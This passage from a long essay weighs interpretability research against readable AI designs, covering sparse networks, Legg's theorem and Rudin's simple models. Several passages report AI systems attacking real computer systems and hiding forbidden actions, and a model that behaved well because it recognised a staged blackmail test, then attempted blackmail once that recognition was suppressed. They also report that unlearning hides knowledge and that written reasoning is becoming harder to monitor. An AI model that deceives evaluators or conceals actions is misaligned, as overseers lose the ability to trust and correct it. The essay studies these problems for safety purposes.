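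A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar change. It used to aim at fully understanding the mechanisms of networks, but now concentrates more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. The change is compatible with Amodei's goal of detecting most problems by 2027, because detecting problems doesn't require full understanding. But it suggests that the team no longer expects full understanding to come soon enough to be its main contribution.

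Partial tools have already been useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The paper also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, so an auditor who only asked the models questions could easily have concluded that it was gone.

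Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that researchers cannot pursue usefulness and understanding side by side. Looking inside a model takes resources that black-box methods don't need. If everyone judges the results by the same metric, the projects that score well will survive, whether or not they explain anything. One of Yogesh's examples is a tool that translates a model's activations into sentences. Nobody can trace which part of the activations led to a given sentence, and the tool may produce content that was not in the activations.

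A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a historical argument for patience. It suggests that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* compares doing without theories of models to doing structural engineering without models of wind shear, which is close to Worden's view of certification.

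For Premise 1, the main difficulty with judging tools by usefulness is that people know how well a tool works only on the kinds of case they have tested. A detector that caught 99% of dangerous plans would be worth having even if nobody could explain it. But without some understanding of why it works, people would be using one black box to check another, and they couldn't assume that the 99% figure held for kinds of plan they hadn't tested.

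### Written reasoning and what it leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a person or another AI system can watch it for signs of trouble. This is the easiest evidence to read because it is in ordinary language. But the text is another output of the network, not a record of its computation, so it can leave out factors that determined the answer.

It is also becoming less dependable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. Lindsey gives this as another reason for the change at Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier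 Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

Anthropic has developed the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading some of this unwritten reasoning. For each layer, it calculates how changes in the activations would affect the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. Researchers can use this to link a pattern of activations to the word it makes the model more likely to produce. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes a test in which researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer about the number of legs changed from eight to six. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed all four of its answers, about the capital, language, continent and currency.

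The lens also provided evidence that a model can recognise when it is being tested, which makes behavioural tests hard to trust. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails in a staged test of whether it would blackmail someone, patterns for "fake" and "fictional" appeared before it had written anything. After the researchers disabled those patterns, the model attempted blackmail in some runs, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test.

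But Mowshowitz notes in *No Space Like J-Space* that the lens may show nothing when a model does something automatically. Claude still wrote fluently and answered simple factual questions when every pattern the lens can read was suppressed, so the lens misses much of what the model does.

### What is still missing

These experiments show that researchers can understand some of how a trained network works. They may not provide what Premise 1 requires, because an auditor needs to know what an agent will not do as well as how it does a few particular things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists greater assurance about the behaviour of AI systems among the field's aims.

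One gap is coverage, because researchers cannot yet read every part of a network. If Cammarata's percentages held for a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, the 2% to 4% that nobody understands would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. The verb circuit needed about 200 neurons, so even 40,000 poles could contain 200 circuits of that size. Most of them would probably be harmless, but a person looking for a hidden aim cannot skip them. Chris Olah, a founder of the field, has suggested that the unreadable part may be much larger. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes his remark that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

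A label for every neuron might not be enough either, because neurons work in combination. Nanda's deliberately silly example is a neuron for pointed objects that takes part in a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a representation of socks. Even GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs. Researchers can use circuit tracing to find the combinations that matter for a given output, but they have to choose the output first.

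The explanations researchers have are only partly faithful, and researchers have mostly checked them on the same kind of text used to produce them. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron that responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare second role related to tornadoes. A description that omitted tornadoes would look accurate in nearly every test but fail in the kind of unusual case that worried Rudin.

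Finally, how reassuring a clean inspection is depends on how likely the inspection was to detect a problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful hidden aim, and an inspection would detect 60% of such aims and never raise a false alarm. After a clean inspection, the chance is still about 4%. If the inspection would detect 99% of them, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Researchers can estimate the detection rate with blind audits, in which one team plants a fault and another looks for it, but only for the kinds of fault that someone has thought to plant.

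## Whether general ability makes any system hard to read

Premise 4 requires a design that people can read and that is about as capable as a large network. Many defenders of networks reply that no such design exists, because anything that capable would be too complicated to read. They base this partly on how networks and their rivals have performed, and partly on the complexity of the world.

### Why critics expected networks to fall short

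In *The AI Race*, Sublime argued against neural networks because of how engineers build and train them. A network's input and output layers have a fixed format, and changing it means retraining from scratch. Training needs an objective whose slope engineers can calculate, which is hard to write when nobody knows the best answer. Gradient descent cannot incorporate hard rules. Sublime also expected each round of training to add less than the last, until improvement stopped.

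The first two objections have become less convincing. A language model's output layer still only picks the next piece of text, but the resulting text can be a program, a database query or a command to a motor. In reinforcement learning, the objective doesn't need a slope, because only the model's probabilities need one, and they have it. A developer can run a program that the model wrote, score it 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails, and then adjust the weights to make successful outputs more likely. Sublime's argument for a ceiling assumes that a network's ability to go beyond its examples shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows. That assumption guarantees a ceiling but doesn't show how high it is.

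Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, objects to language models rather than to neural networks in general. In an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes three limitations. First, nobody can predict every detail of the physical world, so a system should predict only a simplified version of it. Second, a pure language model cannot predict what an imagined action would do in a given situation and search for the actions that lead to a goal. Third, experts who correct a model's answers can never cover every unusual question, so a model that seemed brilliant can suddenly give a stupid answer.

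LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, turns an observation into a list of numbers that can leave out unpredictable details. For a video of a ball rolling past a tree, the list might include the ball's position but not the fluttering of the leaves. A second network predicts the next list from the current one, and in a world model it also takes an action as input. Developers have to stop the encoder from producing the same list for every observation, because the predictions would then always be correct but contain no information about what was observed.

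This offers little support for Premise 4. Both parts are trained networks, and nobody decides what the numbers in the list mean. LeCun welcomes that AI lets scientists skip reducing a process to equations, and he accepts models that predict well without explaining anything. Such a system would at least have its world model in a separate component, which people could query with a hypothetical action.

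### What networks had done by December 2026

LeCun thinks current AI is far behind animals in understanding the physical world and in planning. Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model that Anthropic released in November 2026, is some evidence against this. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic showed the model controlling robots that unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube, and said that its skills extended to tasks it had never trained for. It scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. The previous version scored 27.6% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2 also beat most systems designed specifically for robots. This is hard to reconcile with Sublime's claim about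 fixed interfaces. It is weaker evidence against LeCun, because a simulator is much more orderly than a real environment such as a kitchen.

AI has a stronger record on tasks outside the physical world. By December, AI had solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, and Fable 5.2 had solved two in theoretical physics, according to Mowshowitz. An Anthropic engineer had also asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced one that boots on a laptop. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick concludes that the model almost meets the standard of being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer.

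The "almost" covers large gaps. Mollick finds that the model still falls well behind people in important areas of many tasks. These gaps are hard to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. His definition also leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants.

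Neural networks may not yet be AGI-level systems in every respect. But any readable design that critics recommend instead has to match what networks already do, and no readable system comes close.

### Forecasting the future

Forecasting matters most for Premise 4, because a predictive decision-making system depends on it. On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest in which hundreds of entrants give probabilities for future events. It was the first AI to win, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, cautions that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons.

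Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of the ten best AI forecasters (bots) answers the same questions as a team of ten professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would mean the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
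| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time. That percentage implies a margin of error of roughly six points, so either team could be several points better. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another benchmark in July, but the institute had last collected forecasts from its best human forecasters in 2024 and had to extrapolate from those.

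The winning forecasting systems are opaque networks with added components. Some developers have language models from several companies research different parts of a question and then debate the answer. Developers can also give a bot only the information available before a past event, compare its forecast with what happened, and adjust its instructions. This lets them check the bot's calibration without understanding the network.

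However, most questions in these contests are about what will happen, while the decision rule requires predictions of what would happen if somebody took a certain action. A city deciding whether to cut its police budget, for example, needs to predict how the cut would affect crime. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in a test by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the best human forecasters on such questions.

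Learned models also compete with readable ones in fields where scientists know the equations. In 2023, Google DeepMind's weather-forecasting network, GraphCast, beat the leading physics-based model on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. LeCun gives an example from cosmology, where simulating the whole early universe from the equations would take too much computing. Researchers can instead simulate a small cube, train a network to predict what happens inside it, and use the network on a much larger scale. Readable models helped produce the training data for both networks. The cosmologists' network learned from a simulation based on known equations, and GraphCast from past weather that scientists had reconstructed with the help of a physics-based model.

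### "Tires are usually black"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, has often objected that developers build it from enormous tables of numbers that nobody can read, and he implies that a more readable approach would have been safer. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth (2025) is not sure exactly what Yudkowsky has in mind, but pictures the ideal as a short, elegant program with careful comments explaining how it forms beliefs and makes decisions.

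In a comment on Wyeth's essay, Steven Byrnes asks whether programmers would write facts like "tires are usually black" into the source code of such a system. If they did, the code would be very complicated, because the world is complicated. If an AGI-level system needed a billion such facts, and a reviewer checked one every ten seconds for eight hours a day, every day, the review would take about 950 years.

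If the programmers left the facts out, the code would have to define an algorithm that learned about tires. That algorithm might well be short and readable, but what it learned would still be enormous. The algorithm that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, was also short and readable, and Yudkowsky counts GPT-3 as unreadable.

This argument assumes only that an AGI-level system must know a great deal, not any particular theory of intelligence. That assumption is hard to deny for a system that matches skilled people across most cognitive tasks. The argument rules out an AGI-level system that is small throughout. Byrnes allows that a system could learn in a more readable way than neural networks do, so the argument leaves open whether everything a system learns must be hard to read.

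### Legg's theorem

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gives the argument a mathematical form. It considers programs that read the bits so far in an endless sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next one. Such a predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes. The complexity K of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

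Legg proved that any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n:

K(predictor) > n − c

Here c is a constant that does not depend on n or on the predictor. The proof builds a sequence that defeats a given predictor:

1. Ask the predictor for its first guess, before it has seen anything, and write down the opposite bit.
2. Show it that bit, ask for its next guess and write down the opposite again.
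3. Continue forever.

The predictor is wrong every time. For example, a predictor that predicts 0 first and then always repeats the previous bit would face the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a pattern simple enough for a child to continue.

Generating this sequence takes only the predictor's program plus a few lines that run it and flip its answers, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then this sequence, which it cannot learn, must have a complexity above n. The predictor's complexity must therefore be at least n minus the length of the extra lines.

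A predictor that sometimes guesses at random still fails on some sequences, because a sequence can always continue with whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) reaches a similarly negative conclusion about finding any practical algorithm that could learn from all data a computer might generate.

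The theorem is less damaging to readable AI than it first appears, because it covers predictors that must learn every sequence up to some complexity, while an AGI-level system only has to handle the situations that people handle. Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever.

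Only extremely strange sequences force a predictor to be complex. Legg showed that one short predictor can learn any sequence for which some program, once n is large enough, reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. That includes almost anything people could observe. After n bits, the predictor runs every program up to n bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and uses the first one that fits those bits to predict the next. After 100 bits, this could take about 2²⁰² steps, or 6 followed by 60 zeros. A short program can therefore learn nearly anything, but only with far more time than usable systems have, so those systems have to store much of what they cannot work out again. Legg notes that versions of the theorem hold for measures of complexity that include computing time, so a predictor that is both short and fast will miss some pattern that another short, fast program generates.

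The paper's most useful part for Premise 4 is a predictor that nearly reaches the minimum size. It consists of a short program and one stored number, h, the number of programs up to n bits long that keep producing output forever. To predict, it runs all programs up to n bits long side by side until h of them have produced enough bits. It then copies the output of one that agrees with everything seen so far. If n is 1,000, h could have 302 digits.

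This predictor is about as complex as the theorem requires, but its design can be described in a paragraph, and its only large part has an exact meaning. Nobody could run it in practice, and knowing how it works would not let anyone foresee its prediction for tomorrow's weather. Still, it shows that the theorem sets a minimum length for a system without determining how its contents are organized.

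Legg also proved that once n passes some limit, probably around 1,000 bits, no consistent system of axioms can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If such a proof existed, a program could find it by searching all possible proofs. That program would need only the rules of proof and the number n, so it would be a short description of the predictor, but a predictor this general cannot have a short description. Legg concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly an experimental matter, and companies now train networks largely by experiment. The theorem limits proofs of how much a system can learn, but it does not rule out a proof that a system will never do some particular kind of harm.

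### Simple learners that become complicated

Wyeth expects that someone could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. Wyeth calls this view intuitive speculation and bases it on several hints, including Legg's theorem. Another hint is that for some problems, whichever program you choose to solve them, there is a faster one. According to a rough account under the essay, the faster programs save time by looking up stored answers instead of computing them, so better methods tend to be larger.

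Compression is another of Wyeth's hints. A perfectly compressed file looks random, because any visible pattern could be used to compress it further. If understanding the world means compressing it, a mind full of knowledge should also look random from outside. This is a reasonable explanation for why raw weights are meaningless to people. But a compressed photograph also looks like noise, and anyone with the right program can open it. Reading a system therefore depends on having the means to decode what it has learned, and with trained networks people mostly had to start without any.

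Wyeth also doubts that starting with an elegant design would make the resulting system safe. A language model's basic training objective, accurate prediction of the next word, is already simple, but developers can't tell from it what the finished model will try to do. Wyeth suspects that the simplest learning algorithms would have the same problem, but still thinks a deeper understanding of intelligence could lead to much safer algorithms, because designers could choose more wisely what a system should optimise.

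According to a comment on the essay, understanding a system could help designers block particular failures. Suppose a stranger offers an agent a benefit of 10¹⁵ units, and the agent thinks there is one chance in 10¹² that the offer is genuine. The offer's expected value is 1,000 units, so the agent may give up something valuable to get it. If the designers know where the agent stores its values, they can cap them at a million units without understanding what the agent knows about strangers. The same offer is then worth at most a millionth of a unit. The comment also notes that safety requires blocking every failure, which is much harder.

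### Whether a readable alternative exists

Some defenders of neural networks argue that there are probably no alternatives that are easier to interpret. Every generally intelligent animal has a brain made of huge numbers of similar, simple units, even where intelligence evolved separately. Engineers spent decades on specialised programs for translation, speech and vision, and neural networks outperformed those programs within a few years. On this view, any general intelligence probably has to consist of many simple connected parts.

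These defenders add that networks are unusually easy to study for systems of that kind. Anyone with the file can read a network's weights, and the network carries out its operations in a fixed order, whereas brain cells fire at irregular times. Replacing today's networks might therefore produce systems that are harder to study.

Their main claim is that the difficulty comes from the subject matter. People write about a huge range of real and imagined things, and a model that predicts text well has to represent that range. Any other model that predicted text equally well should be about as hard to read. They conclude that looking for a more readable kind of model distracts people from studying existing networks.

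The evidence from animals is weaker than it looks because evolution can only reach designs through a series of small changes, each of which has to work. It produced legs rather than wheels, but wheels are the better choice for a car. Connected parts can also remain distinct. For example, designers could train a world model and a set of aims as separate networks and control what passes between them.

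The claim about subject matter is also only partly true. Researchers at ARC built a network by hand to find the second-largest of ten numbers. It was larger and more accurate than a network trained on the same task, but easier to understand, so the trained network's extra difficulty must have come from its structure. In Cammarata's experience, ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture also made nearly all the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. These are small systems, and GPT-4 covers vastly more subject matter, but they show that systems that do the same job can differ a lot in how easy they are to read.

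Anyone who thinks that networks can be fully interpreted has a further reason to doubt that general ability makes every system unreadable. A complete and usable explanation of an AGI-level network would be close to a readable program with the same ability, so if researchers could produce one, a readable system at that level must be possible. People might still need to train a network first to find it. Aytekin showed that an exactly equivalent decision tree exists for many networks, but a program that searched for such a tree directly might never find it. Defenders can consistently hold that readable systems are possible and that training networks is the only practical way to reach them.

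### What restricting the design could achieve

Hand-built systems have done better than their current reputation suggests. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using rules and search, without a neural network. According to Sublime, one advantage of such programs is that people can understand why they choose one move over another. Chess programmers kept improving hand-written rules for judging positions until networks overtook them. Some critics think other hand-built methods would also have kept improving, though more slowly, if nearly everyone had not switched to networks. On this view, networks have no modern readable rival partly because researchers put their effort elsewhere.

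That is plausible for chess, but the same approach failed at Go, where the board is too large and the games too long for that kind of search. Even Deep Blue was readable only in a limited sense, because its rules were clear but the full reason for a move could be far too long for anyone to read. It examined 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes of search. A person checking one position every second, day and night, would need more than 1,100 years to check them all.

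The best general argument for a different approach comes from software security. Engineers who want a secure program restrict how they write it from the start, because even a very short program written without restrictions can be impossible to analyse afterwards. For example, a programming language can require every loop to have a fixed maximum number of repetitions. Every program in that language stops, so nobody has to prove it case by case. This restriction makes some programs impossible to write and others clumsy.

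Training a network imposes hardly any restrictions of this sort. Gradient descent will use any arrangement of weights that lowers the error, including one that nobody can analyse. A different learner could accept only arrangements that people know how to check. Most of the mathematics above doesn't count against this reply, because proofs about what arbitrary programs can do imply little about programs from a carefully chosen set. But the reply lacks evidence that the chosen set includes an AGI-level system that a learner could find in a reasonable time.

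One possible restriction is to require a learner to store each thing it learns as a separate entry of a known type, even if it ends up with a billion entries. A telephone directory with 100 million names would be too long to read, but because the names are in order, a person could find any one in about 27 steps and correct its number without changing the rest. If a network stored the same directory across its weights, correcting one number might change thousands of others.

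If a system stored its knowledge in separate entries, someone could change the entry for where penguins live from Antarctica to Canada. The system would then put penguins in its poems about Canada, leave them out of its poems about Antarctica and consider whether Canadians used to eat them. This would give researchers much better access than they now have to neural networks, although no one would ever read every entry. Wentworth's objection to labels would still apply, since people would have to check that the entry labelled "penguin" corresponds to penguins. Much useful knowledge, such as how to tell that a customer is about to lose patience, may not fit into separate entries at all.

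A less demanding proposal is to accept an unreadable world model as long as people can read the system's aims. In the decision rule, this means accepting opaque probabilities but requiring a clear value for each outcome. A superhuman system's world model would probably contain much that people could not follow anyway, while its aims might be short. Designers could try to write the aims themselves, or find where a trained network stores its aims and replace them. A similar, older hope for safe AI was that a small team would work out the mathematics of goals and prove that a system kept its original goals as it improved itself, even if nobody could read the final version.

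This would reduce how much people have to read, but it would not fully meet Premise 1. Even if the hospital network in the earlier example had had a perfectly clear aim, to save as many patients as possible, it would still have withheld the drug because its predictions were wrong. The aims also depend on the world model for their meaning. An instruction never to injure a pedestrian doesn't protect a person in a wheelchair if the system doesn't recognise that person as a pedestrian. So people would need to be able to read at least the parts of the world model that the aims refer to, as well as the predictions that serious decisions depend on.

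The complexity argument therefore defeats any version of Premise 4 in which the system is short enough to read in full. Critics can still defend a version in which a very large system is structured so that people can find, test and correct its important parts without reading the rest. Neither Byrnes's dilemma nor Legg's theorem rules that out, but nobody has yet built a learner that keeps to such a structure and comes close to the best networks in ability.

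## What it costs to build a model that people can read

No readable system is as capable as the best networks, but many serious decisions require far less capability. Rudin argues that for most of those decisions, choosing a readable model does not reduce accuracy.

### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin's main example is the three-rule model for predicting arrests, which needs only a person's age, sex and number of past offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, the proprietary score, and had similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person, which staff type in. If they mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of people will have at least one mistake in their record (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

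A program called CORELS chose the rules by looking for the list with the lowest value of

(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

λ sets how much accuracy the program will give up for a shorter list. If λ is 0.01, it adds a rule only when the rule corrects more than 1% of cases. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical theorems to rule out huge groups of lists at once. It found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

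The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. The comparison mainly shows that a free, public model can replace a secret one.

Rudin's team tried to predict which manholes in New York's electricity grid would catch fire or explode, using records that went back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than a simple weighted sum. Because the power engineers could read the simple model, they noticed mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions.

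### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin argues that a large and varied set of good models probably includes a simple one.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why the set of good models is often large. Many outcomes are partly random, so two people with the same age and record may behave differently. A complicated model can fit this randomness in its training data, but that makes it worse at predicting new cases. Analysts therefore have to use simpler models, many of which perform about equally well. This restriction loses little accuracy because simple models can closely approximate many complicated ones.

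For example, suppose arrests depend so much on chance that even a perfect model would predict them correctly only 70% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. A simple model that captured nine-tenths of the possible improvement over guessing would be right 68% of the time. In a test on 1,000 people, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, so the two models might be hard to tell apart. Now suppose the task is to say whether a photograph contains a chair, and a perfect model would always be right. A simple model that captured nine-tenths of the possible improvement would be right 95% of the time and wrong about one photograph in 20.

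Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. That includes generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each variable. Such a model can show the risk of arrest falling with age and then levelling off, which a straight line cannot do. Breiman thought accuracy usually required complexity, but Rudin thinks he was comparing complicated models with straight lines and decision trees from a 1984 program that often missed the best tree. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores, told Breiman at the time that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights.

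More recent evidence suggests that readable models are often slightly less accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model ranked a case with the outcome above a case without it 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for an additive model. The paper concludes that its results "lean the other way" from Rudin's advice, because predictions based on explanations of the opaque model were nearly as good as the model's own. But as the COMPAS dispute showed, an explanation can predict a model's outputs well without accurately describing how the model works.

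*XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network for tabular data that beat standard interpretable models on nearly every dataset tested. The network was itself designed to use features that people can read, so the result is evidence against very simple models but not against readable ones in general. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which readable models were only slightly less accurate, and a study of public policy that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and readability.

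In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 tables of real data and found that those designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train. People also have to spend time choosing meaningful variables. Rudin thinks this effort is worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences, and proposes that companies selling opaque models should at least have to report how accurate a readable one would be.

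### From tables to language

Rudin does not apply the accuracy argument to every problem. In her 2025 paper, she accepts that enormously complicated networks dominate vision and language, and explains that these problems are "non-noisy". As with the photographs of chairs, they have less randomness to hide the difference between a good model and a perfect one.

This explanation seems incomplete. The next word in a text is often uncertain, and world events depend heavily on chance. If randomness were enough to make simple models competitive, a model that fits on a sheet of paper should match the AI forecasters described earlier. But forecasters start with news reports, not a table of 20 meaningful columns. Someone has to turn those reports into variables before a simple model can use them, and large networks are useful largely because they can do this step.

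Rudin's own approach to images has the same limitation. She and her colleagues built networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures. One network might match a bird's head and throat to those of clay-colored sparrows, then add up the similarities to reach its answer. The comparisons are part of the computation, and these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. But the network still has to learn what makes two heads similar, and people can't easily read what it has learned.

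### Making a language model's parts readable

In 2022, Anthropic tried to make the neurons of language models more readable by replacing the function that each neuron applies with a softmax linear unit (SoLU), which shrinks the values of weaker neurons much more than those of stronger ones. If two neurons have values of 4 and 1, SoLU changes them to about 3.8 and 0.05. This makes the network less likely to spread a feature across many neurons. People who didn't know which model they were looking at could quickly find a meaning for 60% of the neurons with SoLU, compared with 35% without it. The largest model tested had 50 billion weights.

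At first, the change made models perform only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered almost all the lost performance by adding a step that rescales the neurons' outputs. But this step can also amplify very small values, and the researchers suspected that these values carried features that had become even harder to find. Someone who looked only at the readable neurons might wrongly think they understood the whole model.

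In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while restricting the connections between neurons. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until the sparsest models had only about one in 1,000 left. As a result, each neuron was connected to only a few others.

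To test whether this helped, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it with every other part fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

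The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. Early in the network, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention stage uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies its type from the second.

The circuit for closing lists in code is more useful as evidence, because the researchers used it to predict a mistake. The network has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. It estimates the number of open brackets from their average frequency in the text so far. In a simplified example, two open brackets among ten symbols average 0.2, and one averages 0.1. If the text with two open brackets grows to 40 symbols, its average falls to 0.05, and the network should mistake it for a list that needs only one closing bracket.

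Gao and colleagues tested the complete network on long lists and found that it did make this mistake, as did ordinary networks of similar ability. The circuit had given the researchers reason to expect failure in a situation they had not yet tested, which is the kind of knowledge Premise 1 requires.

These readable networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as equally capable ordinary ones, both to train and to run. At that rate, if an ordinary network cost $100 million to train, a readable counterpart would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. The researchers see considerable room for improvement, but they don't expect networks of this kind ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones, and they rule out training a leading model this way.

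Readability was also hard to preserve in networks with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Larger networks with the same number of nonzero weights were both more capable and easier to read. But even the small networks had trouble with slightly harder tasks. The circuit for remembering whether a variable holds text or a set of items was only partly readable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists the amount of computing needed and the limit on size as unsolved problems.

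### How much of a sparse network people can read

A small circuit explains how a network does one task, but a weight in that circuit may also have other roles. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore studied what single weights do across all the text a network handles. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the network's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program describing those places. In one network, a weight mattered mostly near words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

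To test a description, they switched the weight back on only in the places it named. The description passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and if switching the weight on everywhere else undid no more than 25%. It also had to cover no more than half of the text and keep working on text the language model had not seen.

| Network | Share of weights set to zero | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
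|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse network for code | About 99% | 15% |
| Sparse network for simple stories | About 98% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary version of the story network | None | 1.5% |
| Pythia, an ordinary language model | None | 0.4% |

Sparse training helped, but at least 85% of the remaining weights still had no reliable description. Some of those weights have so little effect that they may not matter, and others may have two roles that a single description can't cover. Even among the weights with the largest effects, only about a quarter passed the test, so a network can contain readable circuits without being readable as a whole.

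Another approach limits how many neurons can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer network on short children's stories and let only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main bank respond to each word. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could tell text that activated it from text that did not with 87% accuracy. Accuracy was 61% for neurons in an ordinary network that predicted the stories equally well, and guessing would give 50%. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the sparse network predicted "eat" with 98% probability, and 11 neurons were enough to produce nearly all of that probability.

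The ordinary network had only 1,024 neurons in each of those banks, so the readable one needed eight times as many. When the researchers doubled the number again, about 23% of the neurons almost never became active. They did find that limits on activity were cheap once they were already fairly strict. Across 35 networks, the prediction error L roughly followed

L = 1.70 × M⁻⁰·⁰³⁸ × K⁻⁰·⁰¹⁵

where M is the relative width of the layers and K is the number of active neurons allowed. Reducing K from 64 to eight therefore requires layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same error. Korznikov and colleagues see this as a possible route to large readable models, but nobody knows whether a formula based on children's stories will hold for a general-purpose network.

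A weak structural restriction of this kind leaves the network nearly as hard to read as before, while a strong one prevents it from learning much of what it needs. The exception is a restriction that matches how the knowledge needed for a task is organised. If designers knew that organisation, building it into a network could make the network both more readable and more capable.

### Language models built around named concepts

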